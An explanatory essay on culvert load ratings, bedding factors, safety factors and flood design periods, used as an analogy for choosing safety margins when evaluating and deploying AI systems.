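# Culvert safety factors and load classes as a model for AI deployment margins

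## Culverts, safety factors and AI deployment: the basic ideas

A culvert is a pipe, box or arch that carries water under a road or past some other obstacle. Engineers rate culverts for the weight they can bear, the water they can pass and the years they should last, and in each rating they leave a margin for what they cannot foresee. People who deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem. They test a system under one set of conditions and use it under another, so they have to decide how much margin to leave for the difference. They may be able to borrow the engineers' procedure, depending on whether an AI system has something that corresponds to each part of it.

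### What culvert standards grade

*Hydraulic Design of Highway Culverts* (2012), from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), lists circles, rectangles, ellipses and arches among the common culvert shapes, and concrete, corrugated metal and plastic among the common materials. According to *Definition and Purpose*, part of the drainage guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), a culvert must carry water and support the earth and traffic above it, so its design is both hydraulic and structural.

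Standards grade culverts on four things:

- load capacity, the weight of soil and vehicles the culvert can bear, which for concrete pipe comes from loading a pipe in a test machine;
- flow capacity, the amount of water it can pass in a given time, which engineers set against a flood of a chosen size;
- life span, which Caltrans' *Highway Design Manual* (2020), the manual of California's transport department, defines as the period of service a culvert should give before it needs major work;
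- installation, meaning the bedding on which the pipe lies and the backfill that the builder packs around it.

A good grade on one of these does not guarantee a good grade on the others. FHWA describes road-widening projects in which the old barrel is in good condition but too small, because a town has grown and increased the flow the barrel must carry.

Installation, unlike the other items on the list, depends on the builder and not on the factory. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Reinforced Concrete Culvert, Storm Drain, and Sewer Pipe* (2025) sorts pipe into five strength classes. These are load classes, or standard grades based on the load a product can carry. The specification covers only manufacture and purchase. It leaves out bedding, backfill and the relation between the load in the field and the strength class, so a road may still fail over badly bedded pipe that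 meets the specification for the strongest class. The specification cautions the pipe's owner to match the class to the site and to provide inspection during construction.

### Load, capacity and the factor of safety

A load is the demand placed on a structure or system by its surroundings, measured in a stated unit. The capacity of a structure or system is the largest load it can take before it fails by a stated criterion.

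In the Caltrans manual, the test strength of reinforced concrete pipe is the load that produces a crack 0.01 inch wide. For a pipe already in service, the manual treats cracks wider than 0.1 inch as a possible sign of a serious condition. Testing to the wider crack would give a different capacity for an identical pipe, so a capacity figure is not much use unless the failure criterion is stated.

Two measures compare capacity with load. The factor of safety is the capacity divided by the load the engineer designed for, and the safety margin is the capacity minus that load. Suppose a pipe can carry 1,500 units before it fails and the engineer designed for 1,000. The factor is 1.5 and the margin is 500 units. If the real load is 1,400 units, the pipe holds with 100 to spare. If the load is 1,600, the pipe fails despite its design factor of 1.5.

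The safety factor and safety margin can rank structures differently. A much larger pipe with a capacity of 15,000 units and a design load of 14,500 also has a margin of 500, but its factor is only about 1.03, and a load four per cent above the estimate would break it. Neither measure is a probability. A factor of 1.5 means the structure can carry 50 per cent more than the estimated load, but it doesn't show how likely the load is to exceed that limit. Engineers also use "safety margin" more loosely, for any allowance for uncertainty.

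The load in these definitions need not be a weight. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how many word-replacement rules the language model GPT-4o mini could follow at once, and put the model's capacity at about 37 to 38 rules if failure means getting fewer than 95% of the replacements right.

### Evaluating and deploying an AI system

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. An evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour, usually before release. Testers often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to produce a score such as "90% correct".

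Deploying a system means putting it to real work. A company may open it to the public, sell it to other firms or keep it for its own staff. The deployer usually gives the bare model standing instructions, access to files or the web, and perhaps permission to send messages or spend money. The deployment margin is the gap between the conditions testers have shown the system can handle and the conditions the deployer allows it to meet. A bank has left no margin if it tests a chatbot on English questions about opening hours and then lets it answer questions about mortgages in any language.

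Testing conditions differ from those in real use for several reasons, some of them hard to remove. Automated tests run in controlled settings, and real work is messier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that systems often do well in tests before deployment but worse in practice, and calls this the "evaluation gap". It gives the example of an AI agent (a model that can use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) whose code ran correctly but still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before it was fit for a real project. The report also warns of data contamination. If a model's training data included the benchmark's questions, its score may reflect memorization more than ability.

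There is also a statistical reason. A developer usually sets aside part of a dataset, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the part set aside, so the training and test data come from the same source. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates a model's error rate on the test set from its operational error, the rate at which it errs in the open world, where inputs may come from a different source.

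A model's behaviour also depends on what surrounds it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives that shape behaviour elsewhere, and concludes that assessors should look at the configured system in its operating conditions. Users are a large part of those conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model will perform together. Records from real use can also mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its examples from automated driving, includes undefined or incomparable exposure among the ways an evaluation can go wrong, since a count of failures means little unless the reader also knows how many chances the system had to fail.

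It is less clear how much each of these contributes. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) hypothesizes that unrealistic test scenarios cause at least some of the shortfall. Tests tend to overstate a system's useful abilities, but they may understate its dangerous ones because results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples. A tester who fails to draw out a dangerous ability has therefore not shown that it is absent. Some models also improve when a user gives them more computing time per answer, so a system in use can exceed what its testers saw.

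Culverts also perform differently in the field than in tests, and engineers have measured the difference for some properties. To certify a pipe joint as watertight, Caltrans requires it to go ten minutes without leaking under ten feet of water in a laboratory test. The manual describes the test conditions as optimal and not typical of the field. In the ground, under six feet of water, joints that have passed commonly leak 700 to 1,000 gallons a day per inch of pipe diameter per mile, or 16,800 to 24,000 gallons a day per mile for a 24-inch pipe. Caltrans considers this tight enough where the backfill is good, and advises designers to order a field test where the backfill is not. An engineer who knows both the laboratory and field figures can plan for the difference, but AI deployers seldom have a figure for performance in the field.

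### Safety factors in machine learning

The idea that computing might need something like a factor of safety is more than twenty years old. In slides for a 2002 conference of USENIX, the computing systems association, the computer scientist David Patterson noted that a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed. Bridge builders responded in part with a margin of three to six times the calculated load. Patterson asked what the equivalent margin in computing was, and left the question open.

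*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety mathematically as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when the odds are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the odds are unknown because we lack knowledge that we could in principle obtain. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, normally minimises average error on a sample, which addresses risk but not the possibility that the sample came from the wrong population. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extends the argument to surgical robots, self-driving cars and other systems.

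Both papers use a list of four engineering strategies from earlier work by Moeller and colleagues. Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, for example by building an airship without hydrogen. Safe fail means a system stays safe when it breaks down, like a circuit with a fuse. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. The remaining strategy is safety reserves, which are the safety factors and safety margins defined above.

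To carry reserves over to a model, Varshney writes θ for whatever the designer does not know about how the training data will match the data in use. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h if θ is the truth. R*(θ) is the risk of the best model that anyone could have built had they known θ. The designer then looks for a model that limits or minimises one of two quantities:

- the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) ÷ R*(θ), which corresponds to the safety factor;
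- the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) − R*(θ), which corresponds to the safety margin.

Under this criterion, a model's score is its worst result relative to the best achievable model, across every way in which the real data might differ from the training data. For example, a hypothetical diagnostic model might be used on either of two groups of patients. In the first group, the best achievable error rate is 1% and the model's is 3%; in the second, the rates are 10% and 15%. The worst ratio is 3, in the first group, while the worst difference is 5 percentage points, in the second. A designer has to decide whether to control the ratio or the difference. The same choice arose with the large and small pipes above, which looked equally safe by one measure but not by the other.

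The case for judging a system by its worst performance rather than its average is that some systems make few decisions, each of which matters. A web portal choosing news stories can average its errors over billions of clicks, but Varshney argues that when a hospital will use a model on only a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average.

This does translate the idea, but it leaves much undefined. The formula gives no rule for choosing which values of θ to consider, leaves out any condition nobody thought of, and sets no limit on the ratio. It also compares a model with the best achievable model rather than with the demands of a task, and it has no load or capacity in the engineer's sense. A model that is as good as any model could be scores 1, even if that level of error would kill people, whereas a pipe with a factor of 1 is at the point of failure under its design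 load. The ratio also runs in the opposite direction to a pipe's safety factor, because a lower number is safer.

The only number in the papers concerns fairness. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that the risk of harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else, a figure they derive from the four-fifths rule used in the study of discrimination. Because this limit is a ratio, it would permit any amount of harm that was evenly spread.

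Later proposals adapt the idea in other ways. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses the example of a bridge designer who divides the strength of the steel by a factor such as 3 and keeps all simulated forces below the result. It gives a physical AI agent a comparable allowance, a safety zone of 5 metres. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that developers of general-purpose AI show a margin of safety between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, which they could track through performance on component or proxy tasks. This reverses the test for a pipe, because the measured ability has to stay below a limit rather than above it, and the margin shrinks as the model improves. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes "AI safety buffers" adapted from financial regulation.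 One of its measures multiplies a model's training compute by scores for autonomy and reach, each set relative to the most advanced or most widely used system at the time. Unlike a load in pounds, a model's score can therefore fall because a rival has released a more autonomous system.

### The comparison with culverts

These works all draw on bridges, fasteners, structures in general or finance. Using culvert standards as a model for AI deployment is not an established proposal in AI research or civil engineering, and each parallel between the two fields is an inference that needs its own support. Mohseni and colleagues give reason for caution. They note that the main engineering safety standards do not account for the statistical nature of machine learning, and cite a review of automotive software that found about 40% of the safety methods it examined do not apply to learned models.

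What makes culverts worth the trouble is the division of labour behind them. A factory makes a standard product and grades it in a standard test, and someone else buries it in ground that the factory has never seen. AI developers and deployers often stand in much the same relation. Culvert practice also supplies what the formula above lacks, a sequence of operations with units attached. For an AI deployer the corresponding sequence would be:

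1. Define a load, some quantity with a unit that rises as the surroundings demand more of the system.
2. Rate the system by testing it up to a stated failure criterion.
3. Convert the test result into expected performance in use, as engineers correct a pipe's test strength for its bedding.
4. Estimate failures too rare to have shown up in testing, as engineers estimate floods larger than any on record.
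5. Choose the size of the margin.
6. Revise the rating when the users, the tools, the model or the surroundings change.

The order matters because each step uses the result of an earlier one. A deployer who cannot complete the first step has no design load to divide capacity by, and so cannot calculate a safety factor.

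## How a culvert is rated for load

Engineers choosing a concrete pipe can complete that first step, because soil and trucks have weights. The American Concrete Pipe Association's *Loads and Supporting Strengths*, a chapter of the trade body's design manual, gives the procedure in six steps:

1. Calculate the earth load, the weight of soil that bears on the pipe.
2. Calculate the live load, which comes from traffic.
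3. Choose the bedding.
4. Find the bedding factor, the pipe's strength in the ground divided by its strength in a test machine.
5. Apply a factor of safety.
6. Select a class of pipe that is strong enough.

The method grew out of research at Iowa State College in the early twentieth century. Anson Marston worked out how much weight soil puts on a buried pipe, and M. G. Spangler worked out how much the pipe can support. Designers still use the method, and the American Concrete Pipe Association's *LRFD Fill Height Tables for Concrete Pipe* (2026) follow it under the current national bridge code to list the strength a pipe needs at each depth.

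### Earth load and traffic load

The earth load calculation starts with the weight of the column of soil directly above the pipe. In one of the manual's examples, a 48-inch pipe, 4.83 feet across the outside, lies under 35 feet of soil that weighs 120 pounds per cubic foot. The column weighs about 20,600 pounds for each foot of pipe.

The pipe may carry more or less than this, depending on how the soil settles. In an embankment, the soil beside a rigid pipe settles more than the soil above it and drags that soil down. Designers therefore multiply the weight of the column by a "vertical arching factor" of 1.35 to 1.45, which brings the load in the example to about 27,800 pounds per foot.

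In a narrow trench the effect reverses. The new fill settles against firm walls, and friction with the walls holds up part of its weight. Apart from a small correction for the curve of the pipe, the manual's formula is:

load = C × w × B², where C = (1 − e^(−2kH/B)) ÷ 2k

Here w is the weight of a cubic foot of soil, B is the width of the trench, H is the depth of fill and k describes the friction. As H grows, C approaches 1 ÷ 2k, so the load levels off. With k at 0.15 and soil of 110 pounds per cubic foot, a pipe in a 7-foot trench carries about 6,500 pounds per foot under 10 feet of fill, and no more than about 18,000 at any depth. Widening the trench raises the load until it matches the load under an embankment, so a builder who digs too wide increases the load on a pipe the engineer has already chosen.

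Traffic puts the most load on a culvert when it is close to the surface. The manual assumes a truck wheel carrying 16,000 pounds presses on a patch 10 by 20 inches, and the patch's length and width each grow by 1.75 feet for every foot of depth. One foot down, with 30 per cent added for impact, the wheel exerts about 2,360 pounds per square foot, compared with 120 from the soil. Eight feet down, where the loads from several wheels overlap, traffic adds about 130 pounds per square foot and the soil about 960.

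Designers leave some loads out. They traditionally ignored the weight of water in the pipe, and the American Concrete Pipe Association's *Standard Installations and Bedding Factors for the Indirect Design Method* (2013) reports no documented failure from doing so. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the national bridge code, now requires designers to count it. In the 48-inch example, the water adds 784 pounds per foot, or just under 3 per cent. Heavy construction machines are a bigger concern because they may cross a pipe before the builder has finished covering it. The manual recommends first putting at least 3 feet of temporary fill over the pipe.

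### The three-edge bearing test

The three-edge bearing test measures a pipe's capacity. Workers lay a length of pipe on two narrow strips, and a machine presses down along a line at the top, with nothing supporting the sides. The two criteria are the load that produces a crack 0.01 inches wide and at least a foot long, and the ultimate load, which is the most the pipe will bear.

Pipes come in many diameters, so the industry divides the test load by the diameter to get the D-load, in pounds per foot of length per foot of inside diameter. A pipe rated at 1,350 D must carry 2,700 pounds per foot of length if it is 2 feet across and 6,750 if it is 5 feet across. According to TxDOT's *Concrete Pipe Strength*, road plans specify only the D-load the pipe must support in the acceptance test. The manufacturer then chooses the most economical wall and reinforcement that meet the specification.

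The test also detects differences that don't appear on a drawing. Spangler (1969), in *Factors of Safety in the Design of Buried Pipelines*, notes that pipes with the same dimensions may consistently differ in strength if they come from different plants. Raw materials, curing and the maker's skill all seem to matter, and steel even slightly out of place can weaken the wall.

The five classes in ASTM International's specification, known as C76, have these minimum strengths:

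| Class | Load at 0.01-inch crack (D) | Ultimate load (D) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 800 | 1,200 |
| II | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| III | 1,350 | 2,000 |
| IV | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| V | 3,000 | 3,750 |

The ultimate load is about 1.5 times the cracking load in Classes I through IV but only 1.25 times in Class V, so the strongest pipe has proportionally the least reserve strength after it cracks.

A pipe with a 0.01-inch crack has not necessarily failed in service. Concrete stretches much less than steel, so ordinary reinforced concrete has to crack before the steel can carry its intended load. Spangler regarded such cracks as harmless unless they are wide enough to let the steel corrode. The American Concrete Pipe Association calls the 0.01-inch width an arbitrarily chosen test criterion, but it can still be used to grade pipes if everyone uses the same width.

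### From the test machine to the ground

A buried pipe can almost always carry more load than it did in the testing machine. The machine concentrates its force along lines at the top and bottom of the pipe, while soil spreads the load over the pipe's full width and good bedding spreads the reaction underneath. Soil may also press on the sides, which bends the wall in the opposite direction to the vertical load. Spangler estimated that each pound of reliable side pressure adds about a pound to the vertical load the pipe can carry.

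The bedding factor is the largest bending moment in the pipe wall during the test, divided by the largest bending moment in the wall when the pipe is buried under the same vertical load. If the ground bends the wall a third as much as the machine does, the factor is 3. Spangler called it the "load factor", but engineers renamed it after that term acquired another meaning in concrete design.

Spangler gave typical values of the factor from 1.1, for a pipe on a hard flat bed, to well over 3.0 for one in a concrete cradle. He described an exception for pipes with a flared end, called the bell, into which the next pipe fits. If the builder doesn't dig holes for the bells, the pipe rests on them instead of along its barrel. Experiments by a private research agency put the factor for pipes resting heavily on their bells as low as 0.5 to 0.75, so they may fail in the ground under less load than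 they bore in the test.

*Recommendations for Design of Reinforced Concrete Pipe* (2010), a review of design methods, points out that the bedding factor also assumes the pipe fails in the same way in the test machine and in the ground. A large pipe may fail in the machine by shear, where one part of the wall slides past another, but in the ground by bending. The bedding factor then gives a false indication of strength. The ground can also change after installation. Peter, Chapman and colleagues found in *Impact of soil erosion voids on reinforced concrete pipe responses* that pipes crack at lower loads when erosion has opened voids beside them.

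Measurements suggest that the standard values are usually conservative. Newswise (2016) summarised tests on buried pipes from the *ACI Structural Journal*, in which the measured bedding factors were 1.17 to 1.77 times the design values. This range also means the conversion is known only roughly. In *Behavior and Design of Buried Concrete Pipes*, a study for Nebraska's roads department, Erdogmus and Tadros (2006) judged the method conservative and reliable over the years, but said questions remained about how test results relate to the installed condition.

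### Trading inspection for strength

The older beddings defined soil types and compaction only loosely. After a research programme that began in 1970, the association replaced them with four standard installations that specify both. For each installation, the table gives the compaction required if the builder packs gravelly sand around the lower part of the pipe, and the bedding factor for a 36-inch pipe in an embankment. Compaction is the soil's density as a percentage of the density it reaches in a standard laboratory compaction test.

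| Installation | Required compaction | Bedding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 95% | 4.0 |
| Type 2 | 90% | 2.9 |
| Type 3 | 85% | 2.3 |
| Type 4 | none | 1.7 |

In Types 1 to 3 the builder must leave the soil under the middle third of the pipe loose, so that the pipe can settle into it. Compacting that soil would create a hard surface that concentrates the stress, much as the test machine does.

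Under the manual, designers choose a type according to the construction quality and inspection they expect. Type 1 needs the most of both, and Type 4 needs almost none. In one example, the designer assumes Type 4 because the trench is too narrow for good compaction. In another, nobody has specified the bedding, so the designer expects minimal effort from the contractor and assumes Type 3.

A pipe must be stronger if its installation will be poorly inspected. For a 60-inch pipe under 20 feet of fill, the American Concrete Pipe Association's *LRFD Fill Height Tables for Concrete Pipe* (2017), an earlier version of the current tables, call for 1,199 D (Class III) in a Type 1 installation, 1,953 D (Class IV) in Type 3 and 2,652 D (Class V) in Type 4. The engineer can therefore buy Class III pipe and supervise the builder closely, or buy Class V pipe and hardly supervise at all, but Class III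 pipe installed to Type 4 standards is dangerous.

### A worked example

Spangler's 1969 paper takes a 60-inch pipe, 6 feet across the outside, through the whole calculation. It lies under 43 feet of soil weighing 120 pounds per cubic foot. The builder uses the "imperfect ditch" method, which means digging a trench in the fill above the pipe and refilling it with loose material, so that friction takes some of the weight. For these conditions Spangler uses a load coefficient of 4.3:

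earth load = 4.3 × 120 × 6² ≈ 18,600 pounds per foot

The full column of soil would weigh about 31,000 pounds per foot. Spangler adds nothing for traffic, which hardly matters at this depth.

The bedding is Class B in the older scheme, with well-compacted soil supporting at least a quarter of the pipe's circumference. The bedding factor is:

1.41 ÷ (0.707 − 0.594 × 0.404) ≈ 3.02

The figure of 0.707 depends on the bedding under the pipe, and the product after it represents the pressure of soil on the sides. Dividing the load by the factor gives the strength the pipe needs in the test machine:

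18,600 ÷ 3.02 ≈ 6,160 pounds per foot

Dividing again by the 5-foot inside diameter gives about 1,230 D. A Class II pipe, at 1,000 D, is too weak, so the engineer buys Class III.

For the same pipe under the same soil, the factor of safety is 1,350 ÷ 1,230, or 1.1, at the 0.01-inch crack and 2,000 ÷ 1,230, or 1.63, at the ultimate load. The corresponding safety margins are 120 D and 770 D.

The result also depends heavily on the installation. With no side pressure in the formula, the bedding factor drops to about 2.0 and the required strength rises to about 1,865 D. The factor of safety at the crack is then only 0.72. Even with a bedding factor of 0.75, a pipe resting on its bells would need 4,960 D, far beyond Class V. For a pipe of this size and depth in an ordinary embankment, without the loose trench above it, the 2017 tables require 2,497 D even in a Type 1 installation. The 10 per cent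 difference between 1.1 and 1.0 is small compared with these differences.

### How large a factor

Spangler nevertheless thought 1.0 an adequate minimum for reinforced concrete pipe, if the engineer works from the 0.01-inch crack. He gave four reasons:

- failure of such a pipe does not endanger human life (though culvert collapses have killed people);
- the specified strengths are minimums, and most pipes in a class exceed them;
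- the pipe has a large reserve of strength after the first crack, partly because soil supports its sides as it deforms;
- a buried pipe does not fail suddenly or collapse completely, so there is time to repair it.

A pipe designed with a factor of 1.0 still has some reserve, because the procedure uses a strict failure criterion and sets a minimum that every pipe must meet. The American Concrete Pipe Association's manual uses 1.0 for the same reason. It treats the ratio of ultimate to cracking strength, which the pipe specification already fixes, as the real factor of safety.

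Some engineers preferred to apply a factor of 1.5 to the ultimate strength, which gives the same result for Classes I to IV. Spangler objected that a factor based on the ultimate load in the testing machine has no numerical meaning, because that load has no counterpart in the ground, where soil holds up a cracked pipe.

Unreinforced pipe needs a different safety factor because it has no steel to hold it together. It fails when it cracks, though the soil may support it temporarily. Spangler recommended a factor of 1.5 on its ultimate strength, but would accept 1.4, or even 1.3, where the engineer knew the soil precisely, the contractor was conscientious and the inspection was competent.

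Flexible metal pipe fails by flattening. George Shafer, an engineer at a pipe manufacturer, measured many corrugated steel culverts and concluded that they could deflect by about 20 per cent of their diameter before collapse was imminent. He divided that figure by 4 to get an allowable deflection of 5 per cent, which became a widely accepted limit. The data were never published. Spangler accepted the limit provisionally because he had seen nothing in service that contradicted it.

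A large safety factor can mislead if the calculation leaves out part of the load. Manufacturers of bolted metal pipe claimed factors of 3.5 to 4.0 for their seams, but they had calculated only the force that slides the plates past each other. The seam also bends as the pipe deflects, which pries the plates apart and pulls on the bolts. Spangler warned that such designs might be inadequate despite their high safety factors.

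Spangler thought that an engineer could calculate the load and test the pipe, but had to choose the safety factor by judgement, based on experience of similar structures in similar places. The factor should be high enough to limit the risk of failure without wasting money. It is meant to cover loads worse than a skilful designer could predict, shortcomings in the best design methods, and normal variation in materials.

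The factor of safety should not cover careless work. Spangler recalled a committee on which a city's sewer designer argued for a high factor because the construction department often changed the installation after receiving the design. Spangler thought the city needed to reorganise its engineering staff. The standard installations handle the same problem in a more disciplined way. A designer who expects poor work can choose Type 4, which quantifies that expectation and leaves the factor of safety for things nobody can control.

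### Separate factors for loads and resistance

A single factor treats every source of uncertainty alike, although engineers can estimate the weight of soil more closely than the weight of future trucks. US bridge codes have therefore moved to load and resistance factor design (LRFD). Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024) traces the change from allowable stress design, the only method before 1970, through an intermediate method that put factors on loads. The design manual of Alaska DOT&PF, the state's transport department, gives the basic rule:

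Σ η γ Q ≤ φ R

Each Q is the effect of one load, and each γ is the factor for that load. The modifier η adjusts the result for the particular structure. R is the nominal resistance, and φ is a resistance factor that allows for variation in the structure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 1.3 for earth and 1.75 for traffic, φ is 0.9 and η is 1. A pipe under 1,000 units of earth load and 200 of traffic needs a resistance of 1,833, which is 1.53 times the total load. With 200 units of earth load and 1,000 of traffic, it needs 2,233, or 1.86 times the total. The margin grows with traffic's share of the load because traffic is harder to predict. *Comparison of AASHTO Standard and LRFD Code Provisions* (2000) describes the aim as more uniform safety across all parts of a bridge. Code writers use statistics on loads and structures to choose factors that meet a target reliability index,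 which measures how unlikely failure is.

The current edition of AASHTO's bridge specifications is the tenth, from 2024. Burrows (2026) announced federal approval of it in March 2026, in *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards*. The tenth edition still permits the D-load method for concrete pipe, so a designer can buy the same five classes of pipe as before.

### Why the classes work

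A buyer can use a strength class without knowing how the factory made the pipe. The site engineer's calculation and the factory's test both give a result in pounds per foot per foot, so choosing a pipe only requires comparing two numbers. Any factory or buyer can also repeat the test and apply the same criterion. The conversion from test strength to strength in the ground is approximate, but engineers have published values for each type of installation and checked them against buried pipes.

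The classes also work because a pipe that can carry a heavy load can carry a lighter one of the same kind. One test to 1,350 D therefore covers every smaller load applied in the same way, so the factory doesn't have to test each load separately, and a buyer can safely substitute Class IV for Class III.

A pipe that can carry a given load in pounds can carry any smaller load, but this ordering can fail for other quantities that seem to measure load. For example, a pipe that is safe under one depth of soil may not be safe under a shallower one. In the American Concrete Pipe Association's 2026 tables, a 12-inch pipe in a Type 4 installation needs a strength of 2,119 D under 14 feet of fill and 1,032 D under 4 feet. Under 1 foot it needs 1,579 D, because the soil no longer spreads the weight of the trucks. A Class III pipe is strong enough at 4 feet, but if a road crew later scrapes away 3 feet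 of soil, the pipe is too weak for the traffic above it.

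## How a culvert is sized for floods and age, and how change uses up its margin

The soil over a buried pipe weighs about the same from year to year, but the flow in a stream varies greatly. No road agency can afford culverts large enough for every possible flood. Engineers choose a design flood, which is the flow a culvert must be able to pass, and accept that larger floods will sometimes come.

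### Choosing the design flood

Engineers describe a flood by its return period, which is one divided by the chance that a flood at least that large will occur in a given year. A 50-year flood has a 2 per cent chance every year, so two can come in consecutive years. The name is easy to misread, and in *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?*, Costello (2026) explained to a Cincinnati radio audience that a 1,000-year storm does not mean one such storm per millennium.

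An agency can set the return period by policy, or by weighing costs and risks at each site. According to Caltrans, designers often do both. The State of Oklahoma starts from the importance of the road:

| Road | Vehicles per day | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate or freeway | any | 50 |
| Principal arterial | any | 50 |
| Minor arterial | over 3,000 | 50 |
| Minor arterial | 3,000 or fewer | 25 |
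| Collector | over 3,000 | 25 |
| Collector | 3,000 or fewer | 10 |
| Local road | any | 5 to 10 |

FHWA's *Highways in the River Environment* (HEC-17, 2016) gives the same values as an example from AASHTO's national guidance. The reasoning is that closing a busy city highway harms more people than closing a country lane. But traffic is an imperfect guide, because a quiet road may be the only way out of a village, and a detour is no use if the same storm has flooded it.

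The stream determines how much water a flood with a given return period contains, but it doesn't affect the return period in this table.

Many culverts are narrower than the streams that run through them, so water backs up at the inlet during a flood. The headwater is the depth of this water above the inlet floor. Dividing it by the height of the opening gives the headwater-to-depth ratio. If 6 feet of water stands in front of a 6-foot culvert, the ratio is 1.0 and the water has just reached the top of the opening. At 9 feet, the ratio is 1.5 and the top of the opening is 3 feet under water.

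California's rules for water have two levels, just as a strength test has one criterion for cracking and another for collapse. Caltrans asks designers to consider a 10-year flood, which should not rise above the top of the inlet, and a 100-year flood, which may rise higher as long as it causes no harm by backing up or rushing out. For culverts under freeways and other major roads, the design flood must have a return period of at least 25 years.

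### Estimating a flood nobody has measured

To estimate the size of a 50-year or 100-year flood, engineers can take the highest flow in each year of a stream gauge's record, fit a probability curve to those values and extend the curve past the largest one. Where a stream has no gauge, they use regression equations to predict the flood from features such as the area and slope of the land that drains into the stream. They can also take rainfall figures from an atlas and model how much will run off.

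The results are rough. In one of FHWA's examples, a regression equation gives a 25-year flood of 6,500 cubic feet per second for 10 square miles of land, with a standard error of 40 per cent. The true value should fall between 4,400 and 9,600 about two times in three. Gillespie, Unthank and colleagues, in *Flood Effects on Road–Stream Crossing Infrastructure*, say that such equations typically have standard errors above 40 per cent and were usually developed for larger streams than the ones that run through small culverts.

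Errors of this size can be larger than the difference between one return period and the next. In another FHWA example, the 25-year, 50-year and 100-year floods are 12,000, 15,800 and 20,500 cubic feet per second, so each is only about 30 per cent larger than the one before. A culvert sized for the 50-year flood may be able to pass the 100-year flood, or may be too small for the 25-year flood. FHWA therefore advises designers to check how a culvert would behave across the whole range of likely flows, not only at the best estimate.

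### The chance of at least one exceedance

A culvert stays in the ground for decades, so its yearly risk adds up. If the design flood has a return period of T years, the chance of getting through one year without a flood that large is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent and the chance never changes, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flood that equals or exceeds the design flood is what remains:

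P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

For a 50-year flood over 50 years, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. FHWA tabulates the result for other cases:

| Years of service | 10-year flood | 25-year flood | 50-year flood | 100-year flood | 500-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 25 | 93% | 64% | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99% | 98% | 87% | 63% | 18% |

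An engineer can also start with an acceptable risk and use the table to find the design flood. To keep the chance of an exceedance over 25 years to 5 per cent, the engineer would size the culvert for the 500-year flood.

Exceedances are routine for an agency that owns many culverts. An agency with 1,000 culverts sized for the 50-year flood should expect an average of 20 exceedances a year. These will tend to cluster, because one storm can overload many neighbouring culverts.

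An exceedance is not necessarily a failure. The extra water may stand in a field for a few hours, cross the road and do little damage, or wash the road away. At least one exceedance is likely during the life of most culverts, so FHWA advises designers to work out in advance which of these will happen.

### How long a steel pipe lasts

The n in the formula depends on how long the pipe survives. Steel culverts wear out through corrosion and abrasion by sand and stones carried by the stream. California's published method estimates a steel pipe's life from the acidity and electrical resistivity of the soil and water, because steel corrodes faster where they are acidic or conduct electricity well.

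Gillespie and colleagues, citing a 1965 State of Idaho document, say that traditional galvanised steel culverts typically last 25 to 50 years, depending on the thickness of the steel, the chemistry of the water and the rate of abrasion. They expect a culvert to last 50 to 75 years if the builder lays a natural streambed inside the pipe to protect the steel. This longer lifespan is a forecast, because the design dates from the 1990s and no pipe built to it has yet reached 50 years.

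A culvert that lasts longer is also more likely to undergo a flood too large for it to carry. The chance of at least one 50-year flood is 40 per cent over 25 years, 64 per cent over 50 and 78 per cent over 75. A more durable pipe therefore needs a larger opening to keep the same lifetime risk.

Owners also keep culverts in service longer than the designers intended. FHWA notes that agencies rarely replace a whole culvert unless it is badly deteriorated, because replacement costs too much. When a road needs widening, they often lengthen the existing culvert instead. If the wider road is now in a more important class, its design flood may have risen from the 25-year to the 50-year event, and the old barrel may be too small without anyone noticing.

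### How change uses up the margin

The exceedance formula assumes that the yearly chance of a flood stays the same. Nonstationarity, a change over time in the statistics of a load, breaks that assumption. FHWA illustrates the effect with a hypothetical stream that drains 100 square miles. A designer sizes a structure for the 50-year flood of 15,800 cubic feet per second. Average yearly rainfall then rises from 26 to 32.5 inches, and the 50-year flood grows to 20,300 cubic feet per second. The old design flow now has a return period of about 25 years.

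The culvert can pass as much water as before, but its factor of safety against the 50-year flood has fallen from 1.0 to 0.78. The chance of an exceedance has risen from 40 to 64 per cent over the next 25 years, and from 87 to 98 per cent over a century. If the change comes halfway through a 50-year life, the chance of an exceedance during that life is 1 − (0.98²⁵ × 0.96²⁵), or 78 per cent, up from 64 per cent under the original design. An AI model could lose its margin in the same way if its users or their tasks changed while the model stayed the same.

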